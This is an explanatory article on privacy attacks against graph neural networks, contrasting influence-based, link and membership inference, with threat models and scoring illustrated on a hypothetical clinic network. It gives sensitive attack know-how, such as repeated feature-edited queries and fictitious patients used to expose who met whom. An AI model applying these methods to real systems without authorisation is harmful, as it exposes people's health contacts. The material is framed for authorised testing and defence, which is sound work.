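# Influence-based attacks on machine-learning models, and how they differ from link and membership inference

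## What influence, link inference and membership inference mean

A machine-learning model's outputs can reveal private facts about the records it was trained on. An influence-based attack infers such facts by measuring influence, which is how much the model or one of its outputs changes when someone changes, adds or removes a single record. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. Link inference means deciding whether two records are connected in a private graph, such as a list of who has met whom.

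A network of clinics might want to know which of its patients are likely to carry a drug-resistant infection. Each clinic has its patients' features (age, diagnoses, recent procedures), and a central office keeps a list of contacts between patients. The office trains a model on both. A doctor can then send in the features of some patients and get back a risk for each of them, while the contact list stays at the office. *AI modeling for outbreak prediction* (Donabauer, Rath and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model from a real hospital. It used data on 8,372 patients and more than 125,000 of their movements through a hospital in Regensburg to predict who carried vancomycin-resistant enterococci, gut bacteria that some antibiotics no longer kill. That model links patients to wards, rooms and beds, not to one another. A review, *Multimodal graph neural networks in healthcare*, describes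 hospital contact graphs that link patients with healthcare workers. The clinic example is simpler than both because it links patients only to one another.

Someone with access to the clinic model could try to find out whether the training data included a particular patient's record (membership inference), whether two patients are connected (link inference), or which records affected a particular prediction (influence).

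Learning that a person's record was used to train a model can reveal something sensitive about them. *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions* (Cohen and Giryes, 2022) gives the example of a model trained on blood tests of HIV patients to predict their reaction to a vaccine. The blood values alone do not show that a patient has HIV, but the patient's presence in the training data does, and an insurer could use that to raise the patient's premium. In the clinic network, membership might reveal less, perhaps only that the hospital had tested someone. A contact between two patients can be more sensitive there, if one of them is a known carrier or if they met on a psychiatric ward.

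Measuring which records influenced a prediction is different in kind from link and membership inference. Doctors have good reason to want this measurement, as do assessors who test the model for leaks with its owner's permission. It becomes an attack only when somebody uses it to infer whether a person's record was in the training data or whether two people were in contact.

### What the model takes in and gives out

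Each training record in the clinic network pairs a patient's features with a label, the result of a laboratory test. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to make predictions, until its predictions fit the labels. The loss measures how poorly a prediction fits its label.

For each patient, the trained model returns a prediction vector, which lists one probability per class. For a patient called Ana, it might contain 0.85 for "not a carrier" and 0.15 for "carrier". These probabilities matter to an attacker because a slight change in the input can shift them without changing which class is more likely.

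An attacker with black-box access sees only a model's outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its parameters and gradients (the rates at which the loss changes as the parameters change). Definitions of white-box access differ on whether the attacker also knows the training data. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, assumes that the attacker does. Cohen and Giryes assume that the attacker knows the model's internals but only the distribution from which the training data came. Only this narrower definition works for membership inference, since an attacker who had the training data could simply check whether a record was in it. NIST uses the term gray-box for attacks that fall between black-box and white-box, for instance when the attacker knows the model's architecture (its design) but not its parameters.

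### Names for secrets and a name for a method

Membership inference and link inference are named for the private information an attacker tries to learn. Influence is a way of measuring that can serve different purposes, so an attack can be both influence-based and a membership inference attack.

Much of the confusion comes from how taxonomies developed. NIST sorts attacks on the privacy of training data by what the attacker wants to learn: the content of records, their presence in the training set, a sensitive attribute, or a property of the data as a whole. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, sorts attacks by technical method instead, because sorting by objective puts the same method under several headings. Yet its entries for attacks on training data are still membership inference, attribute inference and property inference,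 each named after what is inferred. An assessor using someone else's test can therefore expect the title to name what the attack infers, but will need to read further to find the method.

Influence can be used to infer either membership or links. Cohen and Giryes infer a record's membership from its self-influence, the effect of including or reweighting that record in training on the model's loss for the same record. In *LinkTeller*, Wu, Long and colleagues (2021) infer whether two people are connected from the effect of one person's features on the prediction for the other. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives the probability that a node in a graph was in the training set. The formula contains a term for how including or excluding that node shifts its neighbours' losses, so part of the evidence for one person's membership comes from the people connected to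 them.

The terms "link inference" and "membership inference" also overlap. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses "link membership inference attack" for what other papers call link stealing or edge inference. Khosla (2026) points out in *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* that a data instance may be a node, a link or a whole graph, depending on the task. If the instance is a link, then asking whether the training graph contained it is a membership question. It is still clearer to keep "membership" for a patient's record and "link" for a contact between two patients, because the office may well want to protect only one of them.

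### How one patient's features reach another's prediction

A graph is a set of nodes with links between some pairs of them. In the clinic network the patients are the nodes and their contacts are the links, which many papers call edges. A graph neural network (GNN) predicts for each node by combining its features with those of nearby nodes. It does this in layers, by a procedure known as message passing. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) writes a single layer as

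$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = \text{Update}\left(h_v^{(\ell)},\ \text{Aggregate}\left\{\text{Message}\left(h_v^{(\ell)}, h_u^{(\ell)}, e_{uv}\right) : u \in N(v)\right\}\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(\ell)}$ is the list of numbers that represents node $v$ after $\ell$ layers, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is the node's features. $N(v)$ is the set of nodes linked to $v$, and $e_{uv}$ holds any data about the link itself, such as how long a contact lasted. Each layer computes a message from every neighbour, pools the messages, and uses the result to update the node.

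In a toy example, Ana has met Ben and Ben has met Carla, but Ana and Carla have never met. Each patient starts with a single number, and each layer replaces it with the average of the patient's own number and those of direct contacts. If Carla's starting number is raised by 1, Ben's number is higher by 1/3 after one layer, and Ana's is unchanged. After two layers, Ana's number is higher by 1/6 because her average now includes Ben's altered number. Ben's is higher by 5/18, which is still more than Ana's increase.

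One layer thus reaches direct contacts, two layers reach contacts of contacts, and $k$ layers reach $k$ hops. Wu and colleagues prove that in a graph convolutional network, a standard type of GNN, with $k$ layers, two nodes at least $k+1$ hops apart have zero influence on each other. This limit does not hold for every design. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* notes that some architectures spread information over several hops in one layer, rewire the graph, or add global tokens, through which distant nodes can exchange information. So if an assessor finds that Carla's features affect Ana's prediction, that alone does not show that the two have met. A second layer would produce the effect through Ben, and a global token might produce it with no chain of contacts between them.

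Message passing leaves two kinds of trace where a link exists. Fu and colleagues (2025), in a study of attacks on graph structure, and Lou, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *GRID*, a paper on a defence, sort link attacks by which trace they use. Either kind of attack aims to reveal whether two nodes are linked. In a similarity-based attack, the attacker infers a link when two nodes receive similar predictions, reasoning that linked nodes draw on shared information. In an influence-based attack, the attacker infers a link when changing one node changes the prediction for another. Fu and colleagues describe changing either the node's features or its neighbourhood.

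Similarity is easy to measure, since the attacker needs only the two patients' prediction vectors. But predictions can be similar for reasons other than a link. Two eighty-year-olds with the same diagnoses and operations will probably get similar risks whether or not they ever shared a room. Stacking many layers may make similarity less informative, because the representations of different nodes can become too similar, a problem known as oversmoothing. Influence is more direct evidence of a link, because a change to one patient's data has to affect the other's prediction. To measure it, the attacker must be able to change that data and query the model again.

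Set beside the corresponding questions for membership, the division looks like this:

| Evidence | Secret: membership | Secret: link |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs as they stand | Does the prediction fit this patient's label unusually well? | Do the two patients receive similar predictions? |
| Influence | How much does this record affect the model's loss on itself? | Does changing one patient's features move the other's prediction? |

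### Influence at prediction and influence through training

The influence in the table's last row differs between the two columns. For links it is usually prediction-time influence, which is the effect of changing one record's features on the model's prediction for another record, with the trained model held fixed. In the office example, it is how much Ana's prediction changes when Ben's features change. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (2018) defines an influence score of this sort as the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives of one node's final representation with respect to another node's input features. It relates the idea to influence functions in statistics, which measure the effect of a training point on a model's parameters.

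That statistical notion is training influence, the effect of including or reweighting a training record on the trained model and its predictions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes it as a counterfactual, the way a prediction would change if a particular training example were altered or removed. Retraining the model without the example measures this directly, but it usually takes too much computation to repeat for many records, so influence functions estimate the change instead.

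To compare the two in symbols, let $f_{\text{Ana}}$ be the prediction for Ana, $D$ the training data, $\hat\theta(D)$ the parameters learned from $D$, and $x_{\text{Ben}}$ Ben's features.

$$\text{prediction-time influence:}\quad f_{\text{Ana}}\big(\hat\theta(D),\, x_{\text{Ben}}+\delta\big) - f_{\text{Ana}}\big(\hat\theta(D),\, x_{\text{Ben}}\big)$$

$$\text{training influence:}\quad f_{\text{Ana}}\big(\hat\theta(D)\big) - f_{\text{Ana}}\big(\hat\theta(D \text{ without Ben})\big)$$

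Only the features change in the first expression, and only the training data changes in the second. Ben can have either influence without the other. If he arrived after the office had finished training the model, his record did not affect the parameters, but his features may still change Ana's prediction through their contact. If the office instead used a model that processes each patient separately, with no graph, Ben's training record would have helped shape the parameters and so slightly affected every later prediction, but editing his features after training would not change Ana's prediction.

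A link can act through both channels at once. *Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) works this out for a simplified, linear GNN. Altering a link changes the matrix along which the network passes information, and it also changes the weights that training arrives at. By the chain rule the total effect on an output is the sum of the two. Writing $A$ for the table of who is linked to whom,

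$$\frac{d f}{d A} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d A}$$

The first term is what the link does when the model predicts, and the second is what it did during training.

Whether both terms apply to a given contact depends on how the office uses its model. In transductive use, the model predicts only on the fixed graph used in training, while in inductive use it predicts on nodes or graphs unseen in training. An office that trains on January's patients and contacts and then predicts for February's is using its model inductively. February's graph is then the inference graph, the one the model takes in when it predicts, and a contact made in February can affect predictions only by the direct route.

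This difference determines which links a test covers. Lou and colleagues define link stealing as inferring links in the training graph, whereas the attacker in *LinkTeller* tries to infer links among the nodes submitted at prediction time. Under transductive use, those can be the same links. In the clinic network, the training links are January's contacts and the prediction-time links are February's, so a test that finds no leak of February's contacts doesn't show that January's are protected.

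In transductive training, it can be unclear whether a node counts as a member of the training data. Khosla explains that the full graph is available during this kind of training although only some nodes have labels, so the unlabelled nodes still affect what the model learns. In one version of the Regensburg data, 247 patients were positive, 801 were negative and 7,328 had unknown status. A model trained on the whole of such a graph would pass the unknown patients' features along its links, so the training data would include their features but not their test results. Khosla works in the inductive setting partly because the line between members and non-members is unambiguous there. Even in that setting, a frozen model can give different predictions for the same patient depending on which contacts accompany the query, so the outcome of a membership test can also depend on those contacts.

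Some attacks use influence estimates to alter a model rather than to uncover private facts. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) use them to work out which small edits to training documents would push the finished model towards a behaviour the attacker chooses. In NIST's terms, this violates integrity rather than privacy, although an attacker may also tamper with training data to make a secret easier to infer.

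## Setting the threat model: what is secret and what the attacker can do

A threat model is a written statement of what an attacker wants to learn, can see and can do. An assessor needs one before testing, because a test result holds only for the kind of attacker the test imitates. A doctor who can resubmit the same patients' data hundreds of times may uncover contacts that a doctor with one query a day cannot. D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Lethe*, a benchmark for methods that remove links from trained models, that earlier work on link inference uses "incompatible threat models", which makes its results hard to compare.

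### What to write down

*Poisoning-based Link Inference Attacks Against Federated Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker by knowledge, capability and goal. An assessor will probably want a finer division that covers what the secret is, where it is kept, what the attacker sees, knows beforehand and can change, and how many queries the attacker gets.

The secret should be narrow enough to test, such as whether Ana and Ben met in February, rather than as broad as "patient privacy". It may also be something other than a link or a membership. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also covers attacks that infer a node's label. In the clinic network, the label is the laboratory test result, which may matter more to Ana than her links or membership. A secret doesn't have to concern a person, either. *Link Stealing Attacks Against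 Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of drug compounds whose structures cost a company a great deal to discover.

For a contact, the assessor also has to say whether it resides in the training graph, the inference graph or both.

The threat model must specify whose predictions the attacker sees and in how much detail. Most of the attacks below assume full probabilities. Returning only the more likely class would hide small shifts, but an attacker might get around this. *GNNBleed* (Song, Kabir and Mehnaz, 2023) suggests that the attacker could instead measure how large a change it takes to flip the class.

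The attacker's prior knowledge varies more than anything else on the list. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) sorts it into three kinds: the nodes' features, some of the true links, and a shadow dataset, which is a separate graph to practise on. An attacker may have or lack each kind, which gives eight possible attackers. More knowledge generally helped, and knowing some true links helped most. Membership tests can also assume a knowledgeable attacker. Khosla trained attack models on between 10% and 80% of the member and non-member records, with each record correctly labelled as one or the other. An outsider is unlikely to have 80% of those labels, so a result at that setting is closer to a worst case than to what we should expect in practice.

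What the attacker can change also depends on when the attack happens. Editing features at prediction time does not change the model, but a hospital that takes part in training can alter the model itself, as the attackers in Yang and colleagues' paper do.

Query limits are easy to overlook because papers tend to assume there are none. In *MAUI*, a black-box link attack, He, King and Huang (2024) assume unlimited calls, arguing that a service would normally give its customers full access. LinkTeller needs about one query per node of interest, plus one with nothing altered. Wu and colleagues point out that these queries look odd because they repeat the same set of nodes with one record slightly changed each time. A service could watch for that pattern or cap the number of queries, though they add that neither guarantees protection.

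### The membership game

Researchers often define an attack as a game because writing the rules requires them to state their assumptions. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker. In an authorised test, the assessor plays both roles.

1. The challenger draws a training set from some larger population and trains a model on it.
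2. The challenger flips a coin. On one side, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On the other, the challenger draws a fresh record from the population that is not in the training set.
3. The challenger gives the attacker this record and its true label.
4. The attacker can query the model and draw more records from the population, and then guesses how the coin fell.
5. The attacker wins if the guess is right.

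Most attacks first compute a score for the record and then guess "member" if the score exceeds a threshold. With $x$ for the features, $y$ for the label, $\mathcal{A}'$ for the score and $\tau$ for the threshold, the guess is

$$\mathcal{A}(x,y) = \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{A}'(x,y) > \tau\big]$$

where the right-hand side is 1 for "member" and 0 otherwise. In the simplest attack the score is the negative of the model's loss on the record, on the reasoning that training lowers the loss on the records it uses.

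The rules favor the attacker in two ways. First, the attacker has access to the population, and can therefore train shadow models, some with the record and some without, to learn what loss to expect in each case. Second, the attacker starts with the complete record. In the clinic network, the attacker already has Ana's features and test result and wants to know only whether the office trained on them.

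### The link game

Wu and colleagues define a game in which Alice holds the links and Bob is the attacker. Alice corresponds to the central office and Bob to a doctor.

1. Alice picks a graph uniformly at random from all possible graphs on a given set of nodes.
2. Bob chooses some of the nodes for training and sends Alice their features and labels.
3. Alice trains a model on Bob's data and her own links, and gives Bob black-box access to it.
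4. Bob chooses a set of nodes for prediction and, within it, the nodes that interest him. For every pair of those he guesses whether a link exists.

In the original game, Alice trains with edge-level differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one link barely changes the probability of any output. Wu and colleagues set up the game to work out how well any attack could do against this defence. The same steps also apply to an ordinary model trained without the guarantee.

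Step 1 is a mathematical convenience. A graph picked this way links any two people with probability one half, whoever they are. Real contact lists are far sparser, and people who meet tend to resemble each other because they share wards and diagnoses. An assessor should play the game with the real contact list or with a synthetic one that has both properties. Wu and colleagues attack real graphs in their experiments.

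The two games differ in how often a blind guess succeeds. The membership attacker judges one record that is equally likely to be in or out of the training set, so guessing is right half the time. Bob has to judge every pair of patients. Wu and colleagues sample 500 patients of interest in their tests, which gives 124,750 pairs. If 1% of those pairs are contacts, only about 1% of the pairs Bob picks at random will be contacts. Being right about 60% of the time would therefore be a weak result in the membership game, but Bob would have done very well if about 60% of the pairs he named as contacts were correct.

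The two attackers also start with different information. The membership attacker has no control over the training data but has the record in question. Bob supplies the training features and labels, as the clinics do for the office. He has Ana's and Ben's features, but he must infer the contact between them from how the model processes those features.

Finally, the secret in the membership game is whether the record came from the training set (step 2), whereas the pairs Bob asks about in the link game need not have been used in training.

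### Six attackers compared

The last four rows of the table below follow Song and colleagues' comparison of the threat models of four link attacks. One of these is the infiltration attack from *Devil in Disguise* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2023), in which the attacker adds a node to the graph and observes its effect on other nodes. The self-influence row uses Cohen and Giryes's assumptions.

| Attack | Secret and where it resides | What the attacker sees | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can change |
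|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box membership inference | A record in the training data | Outputs for any record submitted | The full record and its label; other records from the population | Nothing |
| White-box self-influence | A record in the training data | Parameters and gradients | The full record and its label; the distribution the training data came from | Nothing |
| Similarity-based link stealing | A link in the training graph | Outputs for all nodes | Features of all nodes | Nothing |
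| LinkTeller | A link in the inference graph | Outputs for all nodes | Features of all nodes | Features of all nodes |
| Infiltration | A link in the inference graph | Outputs for a limited set of nodes | Features of a limited set of nodes | A limited set of nodes, which the attacker can add or modify; links, which the attacker can add or remove |
| GNNBleed | A link in the inference graph | Outputs for a limited set of nodes | Features of a limited set of nodes | A limited set of nodes, which the attacker can add or modify; links, which the attacker can only add |

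The similarity row slightly overstates what that attack needs. The weakest of the eight attackers that He, Jia and colleagues describe has no features and uses only the predictions. LinkTeller requires features, but measuring influence may not, because He, King and Huang start from made-up features and assume only that the attacker knows which nodes exist.

Song and colleagues also compare who else can change the graph while the attack runs. In LinkTeller and infiltration, only the attacker changes it. In GNNBleed, other people can keep adding nodes, links and features, as they would in a working hospital. Other people's changes matter because an attacker who measures a change in Ana's prediction has to know that it came from the attacker's edit and not from a contact someone else recorded in between.

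The table has no row for a white-box attack on links, partly because such an attack may be unnecessary. He, Jia and colleagues note that a GNN's architecture often depends on the graph, so an attacker who can inspect the model may already have the links. An assessor can settle this by checking whether the contact list is distributed with the model file.

### A leaked link need not be training data

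The attacks in the table's first three rows target information used in training. LinkTeller can also expose links that are first given to the model at prediction time. Wu and colleagues trained a model on the friendships of Twitch users in one country and then attacked it while it made predictions for users in five other countries. The six graphs have no users in common, so none of the friendships exposed in the attack were in the training data. On the French graph, when the attack used a correct estimate of the number of links, about 84% of the pairs it identified were real friendships.

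This follows from how a GNN predicts. The earlier toy model only averaged patients' numbers. It had no parameters and no training, yet raising Carla's number still raised Ben's because the two had met. The leak comes from the contact list that the office feeds in with each query, so a model can leak links without having memorised anything.

An assessor used to membership testing can easily misread good performance on new patients. It offers some reassurance about membership, because an attacker has little to measure when a model fits its training records no better than other records. But it doesn't show that February's contacts are safe, and a model that makes good use of contacts may well be more exposed. Protecting only the training data wouldn't help either. Song and colleagues leave the defence *GRID* out of their tests because it acts during training and their attacks take place afterwards.

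When the link was in the training graph, though, link inference is membership inference for a link. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) define link stealing this way in *Demystifying Uneven Vulnerability of Link Stealing Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*. The title of *Link Membership Inference Attacks against Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning* (2023) applies the same idea to attacks on embeddings, the lists of numbers that some models produce to represent nodes.

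D'Angelo and colleagues' benchmark tests a clean version of this question. Suppose Ana asks the office to delete her contact with Ben, and the office adjusts the trained model to remove the contact's influence. The attacker gets the adjusted model and the graph without the deleted links, and has to tell deleted links from pairs that were never linked. LinkTeller is one of the attacks they use. Since the deleted contact is no longer in the graph, the model cannot pass messages along it, and any trace of the contact itself must be in the parameters.

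Even so, success in that test does not prove that the parameters retain information about the deleted links. People who met are usually more alike than people who did not, so an attacker might tell the two kinds of pairs apart by similarity alone. Running the same attack on a model retrained from scratch without the deleted links would show how much similarity contributes.

### How realistic the assumptions are

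Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that most privacy attacks are less effective in the real world than the literature suggests. He worries that European regulators treat releasing a trained model like releasing its training data, and that this pushes developers towards differential privacy, which can lower accuracy by ten or more percentage points.

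His argument about membership starts with an attacker called Alice, who knows a few things about her neighbour Neil, such as his age and job, and wants to know whether he was in the training data. If she finds that a record with those values was in the data, Neil can plausibly deny that it is his, because it might belong to someone else who shares them. Alice could rule out another match only if the training data covered the whole population, but then everyone is a member and there is nothing to discover. She might still learn Neil's income from the matching records, but only if those records have much the same income.

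He adds practical objections from a review he co-wrote. A convincing attack should work on a model that is accurate enough to be worth attacking and is not overfitted, meaning not fitted so closely to its training records that it does badly on new ones. The attack should also give reliable answers with a reasonable amount of computation. None of the attacks in that review meets all four requirements.

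Much of Domingo-Ferrer's argument depends on how little Alice knows. In Carlini and colleagues' game, the attacker has the complete record, and a full list of blood values and procedures is unlikely to match two people. Such an attacker can be far more confident that the record is Neil's, but has less left to learn about him. Domingo-Ferrer also sets a high standard of proof by asking whether Alice can be certain, while an insurer might raise a premium on a strong suspicion. Carlini and colleagues consider an attack successful if it reliably identifies even a few people in a sensitive dataset.

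Domingo-Ferrer makes an exception for training data in which everyone has the same disease, as in the HIV example of Cohen and Giryes. The office trained its model on both carriers and non-carriers, so the exception does not apply. If the office trained a second model only on carriers, to predict how long they stay infectious, membership in that model's training data would reveal a person's diagnosis.

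He does not discuss link inference, and his objections apply poorly to it. A doctor who submits Ana and Ben by name won't confuse Ana with a stranger of the same age, and an attack on the inference graph doesn't need an overfitted model. There are other reasons to deny an inferred link. Ana's prediction may respond to Carla's features because both met Ben, and if the contact list is incomplete, the lack of a response doesn't show that two people never met.

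A fair test also compares the attack with what the attacker could have guessed without the model. *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?* (2023) finds that for inferring a node's missing attributes, access to a trained model may add no more risk than ordinary methods of filling in missing values. For links, however, He, Jia and colleagues report that their attacks beat conventional link prediction, which guesses missing links from the known part of a graph. In the clinic network, the comparison would be with a doctor who knows that two patients spent the same week on the same ward and could guess a contact from that alone.

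Researchers who design link attacks disagree about which attacker is realistic. Wu and colleagues describe an international internet company in which one division holds users' interactions, another holds their behaviour, and privacy rules stop the first from sharing its data with the second. He, Jia and colleagues describe a social network that sends its model's predictions to a security firm so that the firm can better detect fake accounts. Both arrangements are plausible and give the attacker a great deal of access.

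Papers disagree about whether an attacker can add nodes to the graph. Yang and colleagues call it "not realistic" to assume that an attacker knows every node's features or can add nodes to a central graph, but they let their own attacker add nodes within one hospital, since a hospital can register patients in its own records. In the setting studied by He, King and Huang, the attacker cannot change the graph, so they reject added nodes. Song and colleagues defend added nodes because anyone can open an account on a service like LinkedIn, claim to have attended a certain university and start making connections. In their healthcare example, a provider books an appointment for a new patient with another provider to create a link.

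Each of these positions is right for some services. Song and colleagues concede that their threat model is "not universally applicable", and two of their findings further limit where it applies. The changes that made their attacks work were often larger than those a graph undergoes naturally, so a watchful operator might notice them. Their attacks also weaken when the model uses only a random sample of each node's neighbours, as some industrial systems do to save computation.

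He, King and Huang make the most specific claim about a live product. They write that their scenario probably exists "in the wild", and cite documentation for Amazon Neptune, a graph database service, which shows how a customer can change a node's features and get a new prediction from a trained model. This establishes that the function their scenario needs is on sale, but not that any company offers it to an outsider over links the outsider is not supposed to see.

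The link attacks described here were demonstrated on existing datasets and models the researchers had trained themselves, not on deployed systems. The argument that real services are exposed is based on how those services work. These experiments can't show whether anyone has attacked a live service, and the victim might not know, since a LinkTeller attacker makes only permitted queries.

### Three threat models for the clinic network

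An assessor for the clinic network only has to decide which attackers the office's arrangements allow, not which are realistic in general. Three seem worth writing down.

The attacker here is a doctor with ordinary access to the model, and the secret is which of the doctor's own 200 patients met one another in February. That information is in the contact list the model uses when it predicts. The doctor sees probabilities for every patient submitted, knows their features and has a rough idea of how common contacts are, but doesn't know any actual contacts. The doctor can change the features in a submission but not the contact list. LinkTeller fits this attacker and would need 201 submissions to cover all 19,900 pairs. If the office allows 50 a day, the attack will take until the fifth day, and new contacts may have made the measurements less accurate by then. The assessor should therefore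 test with the real limit in place and the list changing at its usual rate.

*A clerk who can register patients.* The secret is whether Ana met Ben, again according to February's list. The clerk has no access to either patient's record or prediction, but can create three fictitious patients, record a contact between one of them and Ana and between the other two and Ben, and read the predictions for all three. This is the attacker in GNNBleed. Song and colleagues allow up to 15 queries when the graph is changing, which is a sensible starting limit. The assessor should first find out how contacts get into the list. If clerks type them in, the attack is easy. If the office derives them from bed records, a fictitious patient would need a bed next to Ana's, and the assessor may reasonably give this attacker low priority. In either case, the assessor should run the test on a copy of the system,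 because fictitious contacts could change the risks that doctors see for real patients.

Suppose the attacker is a contractor who kept the model file, and the secret is whether Ana's record was in January's training data. The contractor has the parameters and can compute gradients. They also have Ana's full record, including her test result, and similar records from another hospital. They don't need to query the office, so no query limit applies. Self-influence suits this attacker, but with a GNN the assessor must also specify which contacts the contractor can supply when computing Ana's loss. Khosla tests three cases: links within the training set and within the test set but not between them, all links including those between the two sets, and no links. If January's contact list came with the file, the contractor can read Ana's contacts from it, which is a more urgent problem for the office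 than membership inference.

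## Deciding how the test will be scored

An attack on the clinic model produces guesses about which patients met or whose records were in the training data. The assessor has to summarise those guesses in a figure the office can act on. This is hard because the same attack on the same model can have a precision of 16% or 99%, depending on which pairs of patients the test includes. It is best to choose the measure and the test set before running the attack, so that the result can't affect the choice.

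### The measures

Most attacks give every pair of patients (or every record) a score and flag those above a threshold. In a link test, a true positive (TP) is a flagged pair that is linked, and a false positive (FP) is a flagged pair that isn't. A false negative (FN) is a link the attack missed, and a true negative (TN) is an unlinked pair it left unflagged. The same terms apply to members and non-members. From these counts we get

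$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are linked. Recall, usually called the true-positive rate (TPR) in papers on membership inference, is the share of links that the attack flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlinked pairs that the attack flags. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right.

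The true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) both depend on the threshold, since a lower threshold flags more links and also more unlinked pairs. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC also equals the probability that a randomly chosen link scores higher than a randomly chosen unlinked pair (*Discriminating abilities of threshold-free evaluation metrics in link prediction*, 2022). Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. To find the TPR at a low FPR, the assessor sets the threshold so that only a small share of non-members exceed it, for example 0.1%, and reports the share of members that do.

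Papers don't always use these terms in the same way. *SoK* (Niu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of membership attacks, defines "membership advantage" as TPR minus FPR. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the difference between the average scores of members and non-members. The two definitions agree only if the score is always either 1 or 0.

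A paper on link inference may also report identical precision, recall and F1. This happens when the attack flags exactly as many pairs as there are links, because the number of wrongly flagged pairs then equals the number of missed links. Song and colleagues set their threshold this way to compare attacks fairly. A real attacker would have to guess the number of links, as LinkTeller does with its estimate of graph density.

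### Why a good link test can be mostly wrong

Suppose an assessor tests 500 patients, who form 124,750 pairs. If the graph density is 0.2%, about 250 of those pairs are linked. If the attack flags 95% of the linked pairs and 1% of the other 124,500, it wrongly flags 1,245 pairs, about five times the number of links it finds.

| | All 124,750 pairs | 250 linked and 250 unlinked pairs |
|---|---|---|
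| Links flagged | about 238 | about 238 |
| Unlinked pairs flagged | 1,245 | 2 or 3 |
| Precision | 16% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 99% | 97% |

The attack has the same recall and FPR in both columns. Only the mix of pairs has changed. With $d$ for the density, the general relation is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{d\times\text{TPR}}{d\times\text{TPR}+(1-d)\times\text{FPR}}$$

This attack would have to lower its false-positive rate to about 0.19%, without missing any more links, for half of the pairs it flags to be real links. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because an attack that never flagged any pair would be 99.8% accurate.

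The problem gets worse as graphs grow, because the number of pairs rises much faster than the number of links. *Limitations and Alternatives for the Evaluation of Large-scale Link Prediction* (2016) describes a graph on which even an FPR of 0.0001 gives very poor precision, whatever the TPR. In a network of a million people with ten contacts each, that FPR would produce about 50 million false positives, but there are only 5 million links, so precision could not exceed about 9%.

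A high AUC doesn't rule this out either. Two attacks on the 500 patients could both have an AUC of 0.99. In one, 1,245 unlinked pairs rank above every link, so the attack's first 1,245 guesses are all wrong and its precision never exceeds 17%. In the other, 245 links are at the very top of the ranking and the remaining five are halfway down, so the first 245 guesses are all right. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) gives a milder example of two real methods that performed comparably overall but differed clearly among their top-ranked guesses when unlinked pairs outnumbered linked ones.

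For this reason *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015) recommends precision-recall curves, which plot precision against recall at every threshold. These curves also suit link attacks, because an attacker who wants to know who met whom has to search all the pairs, and the assessor, who holds the contact list, knows what share of them are linked. Precision and recall over all pairs therefore describe the results the attacker would get.

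### Which unlinked pairs to include

Song and colleagues also criticize earlier link studies, which they say mostly drew their unlinked pairs at random. Many random pairs are too far apart for the model's messages to travel between them, so an influence-based attack easily rejects them. The hard part is telling two people who met from two who only have a contact in common.

An attack can do well on random pairs even if it can't tell linked patients from those who only share a contact. Suppose 1,245 of the unlinked pairs among the 500 patients share a contact, and an attack flags every pair within two hops. It finds all 250 links and rejects 99% of the other pairs. On a test with equal numbers of linked and randomly chosen unlinked pairs, its precision would be about 99%, even though it can't tell that Ana met Ben but never met Carla.

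Song and colleagues propose picking 100 target nodes and testing each one against all its direct neighbours and all the unlinked nodes two hops away. In the example, precision would be 17% both on this test and over all 124,750 pairs, since the attack never flags a pair more than two hops apart. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to balanced samples and to AUC, both of which look better when a test includes many easy pairs. It applies less to LinkTeller's original precision figures, although Song and colleagues criticise that attack too. Those figures covered every pair among 500 sampled nodes, so two-hop pairs were present in their natural proportion, and an attack that mistook them for links would have had low precision.

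Some of the earlier results hold up on the harder test. When Song and colleagues reran LinkTeller on two-hop pairs, its F1 was above 0.8 against graph convolutional networks. It fell to about 0.5 against graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, so a neighbour with a low weight may have almost no influence. LinkTeller's AUC against attention networks was still at least 0.92 on five of the seven graphs, another sign that AUC is easy to score well on. The similarity-based attack from *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* had an F1 of only about 0.2.

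The choice of pairs may not explain all of that poor result. The similarity attack was designed for links in the training graph, but Song and colleagues ran it on graphs that were partly or wholly new to the model. They also used four-layer models, while earlier studies mostly used two or three layers. Extra layers make the task harder because they let more unlinked nodes influence each other.

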